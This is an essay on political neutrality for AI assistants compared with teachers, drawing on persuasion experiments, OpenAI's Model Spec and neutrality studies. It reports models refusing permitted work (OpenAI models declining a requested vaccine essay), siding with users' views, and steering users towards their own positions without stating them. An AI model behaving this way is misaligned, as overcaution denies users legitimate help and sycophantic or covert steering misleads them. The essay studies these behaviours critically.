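Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that a model combining every technique that worked would move people 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed 26.5 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

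Tailoring arguments to an individual added less than one point to their persuasive effect. Conversations were persuasive mainly because the model made many factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the inaccuracies do not seem to explain the persuasion, because instructing a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. In ordinary use, a helpful answer to a political question also contains many facts, and the choice of which to include can favour one side even if all of them are true.

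An AI may also be more persuasive than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. A teacher who argued for a candidate in class would probably be less persuasive than a model instructed to do the same.

These figures are poor estimates of what happens outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers doubt that many people would voluntarily discuss politics with an AI for that long.

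### Ordinary answers

The sixteen-year-old's assistant has probably not been told to win votes. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested how models affect people's political views without such an instruction. They first measured where many models stood on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans said whether they supported a proposal on each topic, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a model. Some models were told to argue for a side. Others, chosen because they leaned left or right on the topic, were told only to stay on the subject and behave naturally.

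The natural conversations had no detectable effect. People ended up 0.2 percentage points less likely to take the model's side, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Instructing a model to argue raised its effect by 10.6 points compared with a natural conversation, a gap that resembles the one between directive and nondirective teaching. A conversation in which the model presented both sides had about the same result as no conversation.

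A Yale study did find that ordinary AI output affected readers' opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read an accurate summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Readers of the default AI summaries were 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than the Wikipedia readers.

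The standardised difference is 0.14, which is small. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the reader of the AI summary would be the more liberal one about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the texts made no difference. The effect was not statistically significant within any one group of liberals, moderates or conservatives. No group read nothing, so the gap might be partly due to Wikipedia's account making its readers more conservative. Deliberately liberal summaries had about twice the effect of the default ones.

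The two studies' results may differ because of their topics. Most Americans already have opinions about gun control, but few have thought about the Seattle strike, and a summary has more influence on someone who has nothing to compare it with. That would make the Yale result more relevant to students. But all of these experiments used adults, so they don't show how a twelve-year-old would respond.

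They also measured only one session. Karell told Yale University that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. Aldahoul and colleagues raise the same possibility but note that the effects of one-off persuasion usually fade within days or weeks. Finding out which happens would require following the same users over months.

### One teacher and one assistant

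Even an effect too small to notice in one classroom could matter if it reached enough people. A teacher with 120 students a year for 30 years reaches 3,600 people. If 1 per cent of them adopt the teacher's view on some open question, that is 36 people over a career. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics. An assistant that persuaded 1 per cent of 300 million users would change the minds of three million people.

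This comparison is a little unfair, because society does not rely on one teacher. It would take about 83,000 teaching careers to reach 300 million people. At the same rate, those teachers would also persuade three million people, but not all towards the same view. For example, 60 per cent of the teachers might favour one side of the question and 40 per cent the other.

| | One teacher | 83,000 teachers, split 60–40 | One assistant with a single view |
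|---|---|---|---|
| **People reached** | 3,600 | About 300 million | 300 million |
| **Persuaded, at 1 per cent** | 36 | About 3 million | 3 million |
| **Net gain for the favoured side** | 36 | About 600,000 | 3 million |

The teachers' influence largely cancels out. A student who hears one teacher defend a carbon tax may hear another attack it the following year, and can compare their reasons. An assistant that gives everyone the same view has five times the net effect of the teachers, although it persuades no more people. Its users also have fewer chances to notice that informed people disagree.

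The 1 per cent rate is only an illustration. A teacher has a year with each student, while many users never ask an assistant about politics. Aldahoul and colleagues' null result also suggests that the true rate for one ordinary conversation may be far lower. If it were one person in 10,000, the assistant would still persuade 30,000 people.

However, some assistants give different users different views. Pradhan and colleagues put 50 contested questions of public policy to six models, each time adding that the user leaned to one side. Three models largely sided with the user, so supporters and opponents of a policy each had their existing views supported. Grok 4.6 moved towards pressing its own position whichever way the user leaned. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer, gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies.

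A model that agrees with its users could persuade three million people without giving either side a net gain, because it would push half of them each way. The harm would be that those people became more confident without having met an objection, which is the opposite of what a good class discussion does.

Competition between assistants may not restore the variety of views found in a school either. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and gave them to five models from other companies. Three AI judges classified most of the answers as neutral, but every model gave more answers classified as liberal than as conservative, by margins of 7 to 24 percentage points. When a user checks one assistant against another, the two may therefore agree because of similar training, and such agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

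### Does reach call for a stricter standard?

An AI assistant has a much larger audience than a teacher, so its mistakes mislead more people, but its true answers also do more good. Audience size alone may therefore not be a reason to require stronger evidence from an assistant than from a teacher before it presents a claim as true.

Suppose the probability that a claim is true is *p*. Compared with leaving the question open, stating the claim brings each listener a benefit *B* if it is true and a harm *H* if it is false. With *N* listeners, stating it does more good than harm on average when

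*N* × *p* × *B* > *N* × (1 − *p*) × *H*.

The number of listeners appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*). If a false belief does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the claim should be more than 80 per cent likely to be true. That threshold is the same for a class of 30 and for 300 million users.

This result assumes that the harm to each person stays the same however many people are mistaken, but sometimes it grows. If one class learns something false about an economic crisis, parents and later teachers can correct it. If the students, parents and teachers all learned it from the same assistant, the mistake will last longer and do more damage. If the harm rose from four times the benefit to nine times, the threshold would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. But the benefit can also grow with the number of people informed. Each parent who learns that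 a measles vaccine is safe and has a child vaccinated also protects other people's children.

An AI assistant's reach therefore justifies more work on deciding which claims meet the threshold, but not a stricter threshold for every claim. A teacher cannot spend 200 hours checking one sentence of a lesson for 120 students, but a company can easily do so for a sentence that millions will read. The company can also correct the assistant's answer for all future users at once, although the correction will not reach most of those who have already read the old answer.

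A stricter threshold would also do harm, which a company would overlook if it treated silence as the safe choice. Suppose ten million parents ask an assistant whether vaccines cause autism, and it lays out the arguments on each side without giving the answer that the evidence supports. If this led 1 per cent of them to refuse a vaccine they would otherwise have accepted, that would be 100,000 parents.

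The existing standard for teachers may already be demanding enough. Kotzee (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Belief Debate and the Norm of Teaching* that the best candidate for a rule governing teaching is a knowledge norm, which would rule out presenting a merely likely claim as true.

The calculation does not help with open questions of value, such as whether higher pay for many workers is worth some job losses for others. No one has established which answer is right, so spreading any one answer has no agreed benefit. Persuading millions of people towards the same answer also has a downside, because a vote is weaker evidence of what citizens think after weighing a question for themselves if many of them took their opinion from one source. An assistant's reach is therefore a good reason for it to try less hard to persuade on these questions than an individual teacher might.

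The experiments are a weaker reason for an assistant never to state a view. Their strong effects came from models that argued for a side over several rounds, and none of these studies compared a single, clearly labelled opinion with silence. Withholding an opinion also does not remove political lean. The Yale summaries stated no opinion, yet their readers ended up slightly more liberal than readers of Wikipedia.

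Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give a different reason for even-handedness. They think a divided society benefits from having some sources of information that both sides trust. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. An answer with one short paragraph for each side won similar approval from supporters and opponents, with an average gap of less than 5 per cent. Its approval was less than 10 per cent lower than that of an answer that took the reader's side. A company would therefore lose little goodwill among its users if its assistant presented both sides of such questions.

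## Which questions an AI should answer with a verdict

Under the epistemic criterion, an AI assistant should give a *verdict* on settled questions, meaning it should state which side is right, and explain open questions without taking a side. A balanced answer suits the disputed issues that Stray and colleagues tested, but not every question that divides the public. For example, an assistant that gave one paragraph to each side on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead its users.

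### The criterion applied to four prompts

If a user asks whether humans are causing global warming, the assistant should say yes and explain why. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and burning fossil fuels has raised its concentration in the air by about half since the eighteenth century. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the upper atmosphere has cooled, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. How much warming to expect is less certain. In 2021 the United Nations' climate panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius, and the assistant should give that range rather than a single figure.

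If a user asks whether the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, the assistant should say no. Donald Trump's campaign and its allies brought dozens of lawsuits, and almost all of them failed. Georgia recounted its five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won. Republican state senators in Arizona commissioned a review of the ballots in the state's largest county, and it found slightly more votes for Biden than the official count had. Trump's attorney general said the Justice Department had not found fraud large enough to change the outcome.

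Some people who call the election stolen mean something other than fraud, for example that states changed their voting rules unfairly during the pandemic. The evidence against fraud does not settle that complaint, which is partly about fairness. The assistant should therefore answer the question in its ordinary sense, then mention the other complaint if the user seems to have it in mind.

Whether to adopt a carbon tax is an open question, though parts of it are settled. A carbon tax makes fossil fuels more expensive, and people generally buy less of something when its price rises. But people can reasonably disagree about how much today's households should pay to protect later generations. The assistant can leave such priorities to the user and still give a verdict on what follows from them. If a user wants to cut emissions as cheaply as possible and does not mind who bears the cost, it can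 say that a carbon tax fits those aims well.

Such conditional answers are less useful when the question is whether abortion is wrong, because people disagree mainly about the premises. Someone who thinks a foetus has the same right to life as a child does not need help working out what follows. The assistant should explain the main positions without choosing one, but it should correct factual mistakes. For example, if a user believes that abortion causes breast cancer, the assistant should say that researchers have found no such link.

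Each of the four prompts has settled and open parts. If a company labelled whole topics as sensitive and told its assistant to be balanced on all of them, the assistant would get the causes of global warming wrong. If the company instead labelled climate change as settled, the assistant might endorse a carbon tax as though the science required one.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has separate rules for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations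 such as genocide and slavery, which the assistant should clearly say are wrong.

These rules give nearly the same results as the epistemic criterion on all four prompts. Global warming and the 2020 election are factual questions with strong evidence on one side. Abortion is a moral question, so the assistant takes no stance. The document's closest example to the carbon tax is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. OpenAI's model answer to that question gives the case for each side and ends with the considerations a government would have to balance.

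Hand's epistemic criterion and OpenAI's general rule can differ on moral questions that have decisive answers. Hand would have a teacher treat the moral status of homosexuality as settled, because he thinks the arguments against homosexuality fail. Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant would instead describe how views on it differ across cultures. The rule treats moral questions as open because they are moral, except where basic rights are at stake, which makes it similar to the political criterion.

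Another of OpenAI's rules might lead to Hand's answer. The assistant should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality" where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". OpenAI's example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. If Hand is right about the arguments, there is no valid case against homosexuality either, and the assistant should say so. But OpenAI does not explain how to tell whether a perspective is valid, just as the English guidance for schools does not define a "legitimate" view.

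OpenAI also tells the assistant to give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The epistemic criterion uses only evidence, while the behavioural criterion uses only acceptance. If a third of a country accepts a claim that has almost no evidence, the assistant has to decide whether acceptance or evidence matters more. The conflict is smaller if "acceptance" means acceptance among reliable sources, which OpenAI mentions in the sentence before the quoted one.

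Even when a question has a clear answer, OpenAI wants the assistant to inform people and not "try to persuade the user". The assistant may, for example, explain that a theory has no evidence behind it. Hand's directive teacher, by contrast, aims for students to believe the settled answer. If a user replies that the election audits were rigged as well, the assistant could explain who ran them and how observers from both parties monitored them, but it should not keep arguing until the user agrees.

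This restraint is reasonable with an adult who asked a question and can judge the reply, but it is harder to defend when a mistake would hurt someone. If a parent is about to refuse a measles vaccine because of a false rumour, Tillson's argument about the smoker gives the assistant a reason to address the rumour directly, even after the parent has dismissed the first answer.

An AI cannot satisfy these rules by refusing to answer. OpenAI calls refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo, and Journell thought the same about teachers' silence. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to steer users through selective emphasis or by leaving out certain viewpoints. A teacher who did this would be steering students covertly.

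### What changed in October 2026

In late October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to judge well in situations their instructions do not cover.

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec seems to have changed little about how the model should handle disputed questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists objectivity among the stronger defaults that OpenAI kept. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) likewise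 reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. The 2025 version already required an explicit instruction to override this default. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds them "philosophically and practically similar".

The rule against guessing matters more now that OpenAI has added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Someone who has spent months getting help with Republican campaign leaflets may hope for a particular answer about the 2020 election. The assistant can use that history to skip the basics of how states count votes, but not to change the verdict. Pradhan and colleagues found that three of six models largely sided with the user, which suggests that this is a real risk.

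Even when an explicit instruction makes an answer one-sided, the reader may not realise it. In an example from the 2025 version, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the assistant says no and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It has a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

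Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and teach the model little about difficult cases. The same is true of the older examples on objectivity. Few people need a rule to know that the Earth is not flat, that genocide is wrong or that tall people may play sports. A model that has learned from those examples still has to work out what to say about gay relationships, or about whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

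### The American government's requirement

Governments can also influence these rules through what they buy. Stray and colleagues note that the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors in July 2025. The executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

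Truth-seeking is close to the epistemic criterion, since it makes the answer depend on the evidence. Ideological neutrality is closer to English education law, which forbids schools to promote partisan views, however good the arguments for them are. Under both conditions, an assistant would give verdicts on global warming and the 2020 election but withhold them on the carbon tax and abortion.

The truthfulness and neutrality conditions can conflict when an ideology includes factual claims. Researchers in the United States have repeatedly sent employers matching job applications under different names and found that typically white names get more callbacks than typically Black names. An assistant that reports this is being truthful, but an official who associates the finding with diversity programmes might call the assistant partisan. Whoever applies the neutrality condition must first decide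 whether a claim is a finding or a dogma, and a government that has named one ideology as its example of dogma is not impartial in making that decision.

The 2020 election raises a similar difficulty. Trump, who signed the order, has long claimed that he won. The order's wording supports an AI saying plainly that he didn't, but a company that wants federal contracts has a commercial reason to soften that answer.

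### Can an assistant be neutral at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no assistant can be fully politically neutral, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Taking a middle position favours moderate views, which are political too, and taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject.

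Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. Developers train models on human writing and human ratings, both of which contain biases. Models produce their answers partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average could still lean to one side in a particular conversation. Neutrality is hard to check because nobody can fully predict an answer's consequences or be certain of a developer's intentions.

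These arguments weaken the government's requirement more than they weaken the epistemic criterion. A teacher who follows the criterion does not claim that a lesson will affect every side equally. The criterion requires telling people that the 2020 election was not stolen, even though this helps one party more than the other. The criterion also openly favours rationality over other values. Bias in the training data is still a problem because it can lead a model to misjudge the evidence.

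Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers can still approximate it. The table applies them to a user's question about a carbon tax.

| Technique | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as which countries have a carbon tax |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable positions |
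| Output transparency | An answer that may take a side, with a label that describes its bias |
| Uniform neutrality | Much the same answer that anyone else would get, whatever the assistant knows about them |
| Reflective neutrality | An assistant that shares the user's politics |
| System transparency | An assistant whose overall bias is described to its users |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants that give different answers |

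Each technique has drawbacks. Refusal frustrates users and can keep important information from them, such as what their rights are. Avoidance can introduce its own bias. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may think the assistant endorses that share. Pluralism can produce long, tiring answers and make a weak position look as credible as a strong one, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism".

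On whether the 2020 election was stolen, reflective neutrality would be the worst choice, because the assistant would agree with users who believed it was. Uniform neutrality would work much better. The assistant would treat users equally by telling both Democrats and Republicans that the election was not stolen, and it would not have to present the two answers as equally credible.

Reasonable pluralism suits questions about the carbon tax and abortion, but it depends on knowing which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left it vague. They warn that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who pursues neutrality may have to include misinformation. A developer using their techniques therefore still needs something like the epistemic criterion to decide which views to include.

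### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues propose defining a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of highly and about equally. They measure approval by asking people on each side, so the definition does not depend on a developer's opinion of which views are reasonable.

Let *s*₁ be the average approval that an answer *y* gets from one side and *s*₂ its average approval from the other, each on a scale from 0 to 1. First remove every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, *P*. The answer with *maximum equal approval*, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

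*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* in *P*.

The table shows how this works for a carbon tax, with invented figures.

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Argues against the tax | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Yes |
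| Refuses to discuss it | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that gives the best case for each. That balanced answer therefore has maximum equal approval. This criterion has an advantage over measures of bias alone, which an assistant could pass by refusing to say anything.

To test the idea, Stray and colleagues adapted 200 prompts on their 20 issues from Reddit posts. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to angry ones. Models from five companies answered them in their usual way, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also wrote balanced and one-sided answers. Each participant rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.

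The balanced answers scored 0.68 with people on the more conservative side and 0.69 with those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and just under 0.50 with the other. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, while no other kind of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. The models' usual answers were more popular with liberals, except for those from Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, which leaned different ways on different issues. The gap was largest for GPT, whose usual answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives.

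Some participants disliked balanced answers, though the averages do not show it. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". If the epistemic criterion correctly classes abortion as an open question, an assistant should give the balanced answer even to users who do not want it.

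Approval is also an imperfect measure of fairness, since people judge their own side leniently, as Torres found when he asked about teachers. Measuring approval on both sides partly corrects for this, because supporters of a carbon tax may forgive a weak argument in its favour, but opponents probably will not.

### A factual question that divides the public

Stray and colleagues designed their method for questions of value. They asked participants about policies such as carbon taxes and avoided factual questions such as whether the climate is changing. The method could still produce an answer to a factual question, but the answer might be bad.

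Suppose a user asks an AI whether Biden's win in the 2020 election was fraudulent. Using invented figures again, a plain "no" scores 0.85 with people who accept the result and 0.15 with people who think the win was fraudulent. An answer that calls the matter disputed and gives both sides scores 0.55 with each group. A third answer, which says no, describes why people suspected fraud and explains how officials checked, scores 0.80 with those who accept the result and 0.35 with the doubters. All three are on the frontier, but the method would select the "disputed" answer because it has no gap between the groups' scores, and this would mislead users into thinking a settled question is open.

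If the doubters gave the careful explanation 0.60 instead of 0.35, both groups would prefer it to the "disputed" answer, which would drop off the frontier. The method would then select the careful "no". Stray and colleagues expect something like this because people object to misleading arguments, which should push the best answer towards the truth. They admit that this is an empirical question for later research. The answer probably depends on the topic, since people who distrust courts and election officials may not be impressed by a patient account of what those officials found.

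They suggest including a position when enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible in the abstract, which makes the difficulty worse. Under one rule they describe, an answer with room for three positions should represent any like-minded group that makes up at least a third of the population. This is a more exact version of the behavioural criterion and has the same weakness. If a third of Americans came to believe that vaccines cause autism, the answer would have to include that belief.

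Stray and colleagues reply that a belief with so many followers is no longer a fringe position, and that suppressing it may drive its followers out of democratic politics. This is a good reason to mention the belief and take its followers' concerns seriously. But an assistant that explains why people think vaccines cause autism, and then why they are mistaken, has not suppressed the belief. Stray and colleagues themselves say that if one side has better arguments, those arguments "*should* persuade".

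A developer could use both methods, first removing answers that contradict decisive evidence and then choosing, from those that remain, the one with maximum equal approval. For the carbon tax, this would normally give the balanced answer. For the election, it would give the version of "no" that doubters find easiest to accept. The developer would still need some way to judge the evidence, a step the approval method was meant to avoid in disputes over values.

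### Stress tests and the vaccine essay

Written rules do not guarantee that models will agree on how to apply them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used AI to write more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. In more than 220,000 cases at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary conversations.

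The researchers also asked three AI models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's rules. Pairs of judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements they examined came from different interpretations of the rules rather than from oversights.

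In one case a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused, and Zhang and colleagues think this broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI tells its models to present perspectives "from any point of an opinion spectrum" on request and not to avoid topics because they are controversial. Zhang and colleagues also argue that vaccine safety has become politicised, and ask whose judgment of the facts a model should follow.

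Politicisation alone would reopen the question under the behavioural criterion, but not under the epistemic one. Even so, Zhang and colleagues may be right that the models should have written the essay. A biology teacher who is certain that vaccines do more good than harm could still ask students to write the strongest case against them, so that the class can find the mistakes in it. A user who asks for an essay has not asked the assistant what is true, but if the same user asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, the assistant should say no.

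Unlike a classroom exercise, the vaccine essay could circulate online without anyone to correct it, and some readers might refuse a vaccine because of it. OpenAI's example of an argument that Stalin was a good leader suggests a compromise, in which the model writes the argument but also mentions that his regime killed millions of people. A vaccine essay could similarly begin with what researchers have found, although a user who wanted propaganda could delete that part.

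The AI judges disagreed about a request involving settled science. A parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained no scientific falsehoods. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet thought that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The judges disagreed about what an assistant must do when a question has a settled answer, since neither suggested that evolution was in doubt.

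The epistemic criterion does not fully resolve this, because it concerns how to teach a question once it comes up. Tillson's argument about harm helps more. The parent already knows about evolution and has decided against it, but the children might start college biology without having encountered its central theory. The assistant should at least tell the parent that the curriculum would leave this gap, since the parent also asked for help with college.

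### Who decides that a question is settled?

An assistant can rely on the authority of experts, as a teacher does. But a company decides which texts to train it on, which sources it should trust, and how raters should score its answers. The assistant then applies what it has learned to questions that nobody at the company has considered. A mistake at any of these stages could make its answer differ from the experts' conclusions.

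To check its rules against public opinion, OpenAI asked people to rank possible answers and compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI points out that it had previously trained this model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules and may explain some of the agreement. It also concedes that people could interpret the opinion-spectrum rule, at issue in the vaccine case, in many ways. Public agreement with an answer is better evidence that people like it than that it is correct.

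Publishing the rules helps outsiders find mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". But the 2025 rules do not list which disputed questions OpenAI considers settled, so outsiders have to infer this from the models' answers. For the few hundred disputed questions that people ask most often, a company could publish whether it considers each one settled, the evidence and experts it relied on, and what would lead it to change the classification. The number of people who read each answer would justify the expense.

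The assistant can also show when it is relying on experts. An answer such as "Climate scientists agree that humans are causing the warming, and here is how they know" gives users something to check, whereas they have to trust the company if the assistant only says that the question is settled. Mentioning the experts also makes it easier to notice when an assistant has overstated their agreement, for example by presenting most economists' support for a policy as proof that a country should adopt it.

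Companies cannot so easily leave moral questions to experts, because it is less clear who the experts are. OpenAI made its own judgement when it told its models to say that slavery is wrong, and it was right to do so. A harder case is whether gay relationships are wrong. Dozens of countries still criminalise them, so a company that wants users everywhere has a commercial reason to present the question as open. If the company thinks the arguments on one side fail, it should not present the question as open to protect its sales.

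An assistant might also reach a well-founded conclusion before the experts do. Suppose it finds an error in the main studies behind a common medical treatment that doctors still agree works. It may have good reason to doubt them, much as a careful reader of Darwin had good reason to doubt that species were fixed when most naturalists still believed it. The assistant should tell the patient what doctors currently believe and explain the possible error, since repeating only the consensus would hide something important. But nobody else has checked its argument, so it shouldn't announce that the treatment is useless. It should suggest that the patient raise the possible error with a doctor before stopping the treatment.

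## Whether an AI should disclose its own view

A user who gets a balanced answer to an open question, such as whether abortion is wrong, may then ask what the assistant itself thinks. The sixteen-year-old who asked how the government teacher voted might ask an assistant who it would vote for. Unlike the teacher, an assistant has never voted, so it is less clear what it would be disclosing.

### What an AI's own view could be

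A teacher usually holds a political view before anyone asks about it and acts on it outside the classroom. People disagree about whether a language model can believe anything, but researchers can avoid the question by defining a model's position as the side it picks when it has to choose.

Pradhan and colleagues use this definition. They give a model a question and two opposing answers, and ask which it would choose if it had to. They repeat this six times and vary which answer comes first. They stress that the result describes the model's behaviour, not a belief. A model nearly always has a position in this sense, though it may be weak. Only 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question produced an even split.

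A position of this kind can be much easier to change than a teacher's vote. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked nine older models about contentious American issues, with and without arguments to read first. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It always supported removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 per cent of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut negative verdicts to 7 per cent.

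Other positions were firmer. In nearly two-fifths of the combinations of model and issue, the model picked the same side at least 95 per cent of the time when given no arguments, and on some issues even one-sided arguments did not change its position. But an assistant often searches the web before it answers. If it then reports a view, the user cannot tell whether the view is a stable tendency of the model or a result of the pages it happened to find.

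### Four ways of asking the same question

Pradhan and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's position affects the help it gives. They wrote or collected 220 questions with no agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They put each question in four framings to GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect: Ministral, Qwen and Muse Glimmer.

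| Framing | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | The side the model would pick if it had to |
| Advocacy | The strongest argument for a given side |
| Hypothetical | Help thinking through a question someone has asked the user, who leans towards one side |
| Advice | Help with the user's own decision, when the user leans towards one side |

The last three framings each had two versions, one for each side of the question. Every request began a new conversation, so the model's earlier choice could not affect its later answers. Two other AI models scored each answer from −4 to +4 by which side it supported and how strongly. The researchers set the signs so that a positive score always meant support for the side the model had picked in the forced choice.

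Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* the score when the user leans the other way. The two measures are

*own influence* = (*a* + *b*) / 2, and *ask influence* = (*a* − *b*) / 2.

Own influence measures how far the answers favour the model's side regardless of who is asking, while ask influence measures how far they follow the user. The table applies the formulas to two invented cases and two pairs of replies from the study.

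| Case | *a* | *b* | Own influence | Ask influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always agrees with the user | +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| A model that gives both users a balanced answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok on cancelling student debt, which it opposed | +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sonnet on asking a friend what rent they pay, which it found acceptable | +1.5 | +2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

### Steering without stating a view

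In the advocacy framing, all six models argued for either side at almost full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and own influence was close to zero. A company that tests only by requesting essays for both sides would therefore find no problem with any of these models.

The models diverged once the user asked for help with thinking. The table gives the results for the hypothetical framing. Its first three columns of figures cover the policy questions, and the last covers all five topics.

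| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Critical replies that state the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 1% |
| Ministral | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 6% |
| Qwen | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 0% |

When the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by another half point on average, and own influence stayed about the same. Models also pushed their own side least on policy. Every model pushed more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy, and Pradhan and colleagues found no public test of bias in moral advice comparable to those for political bias.

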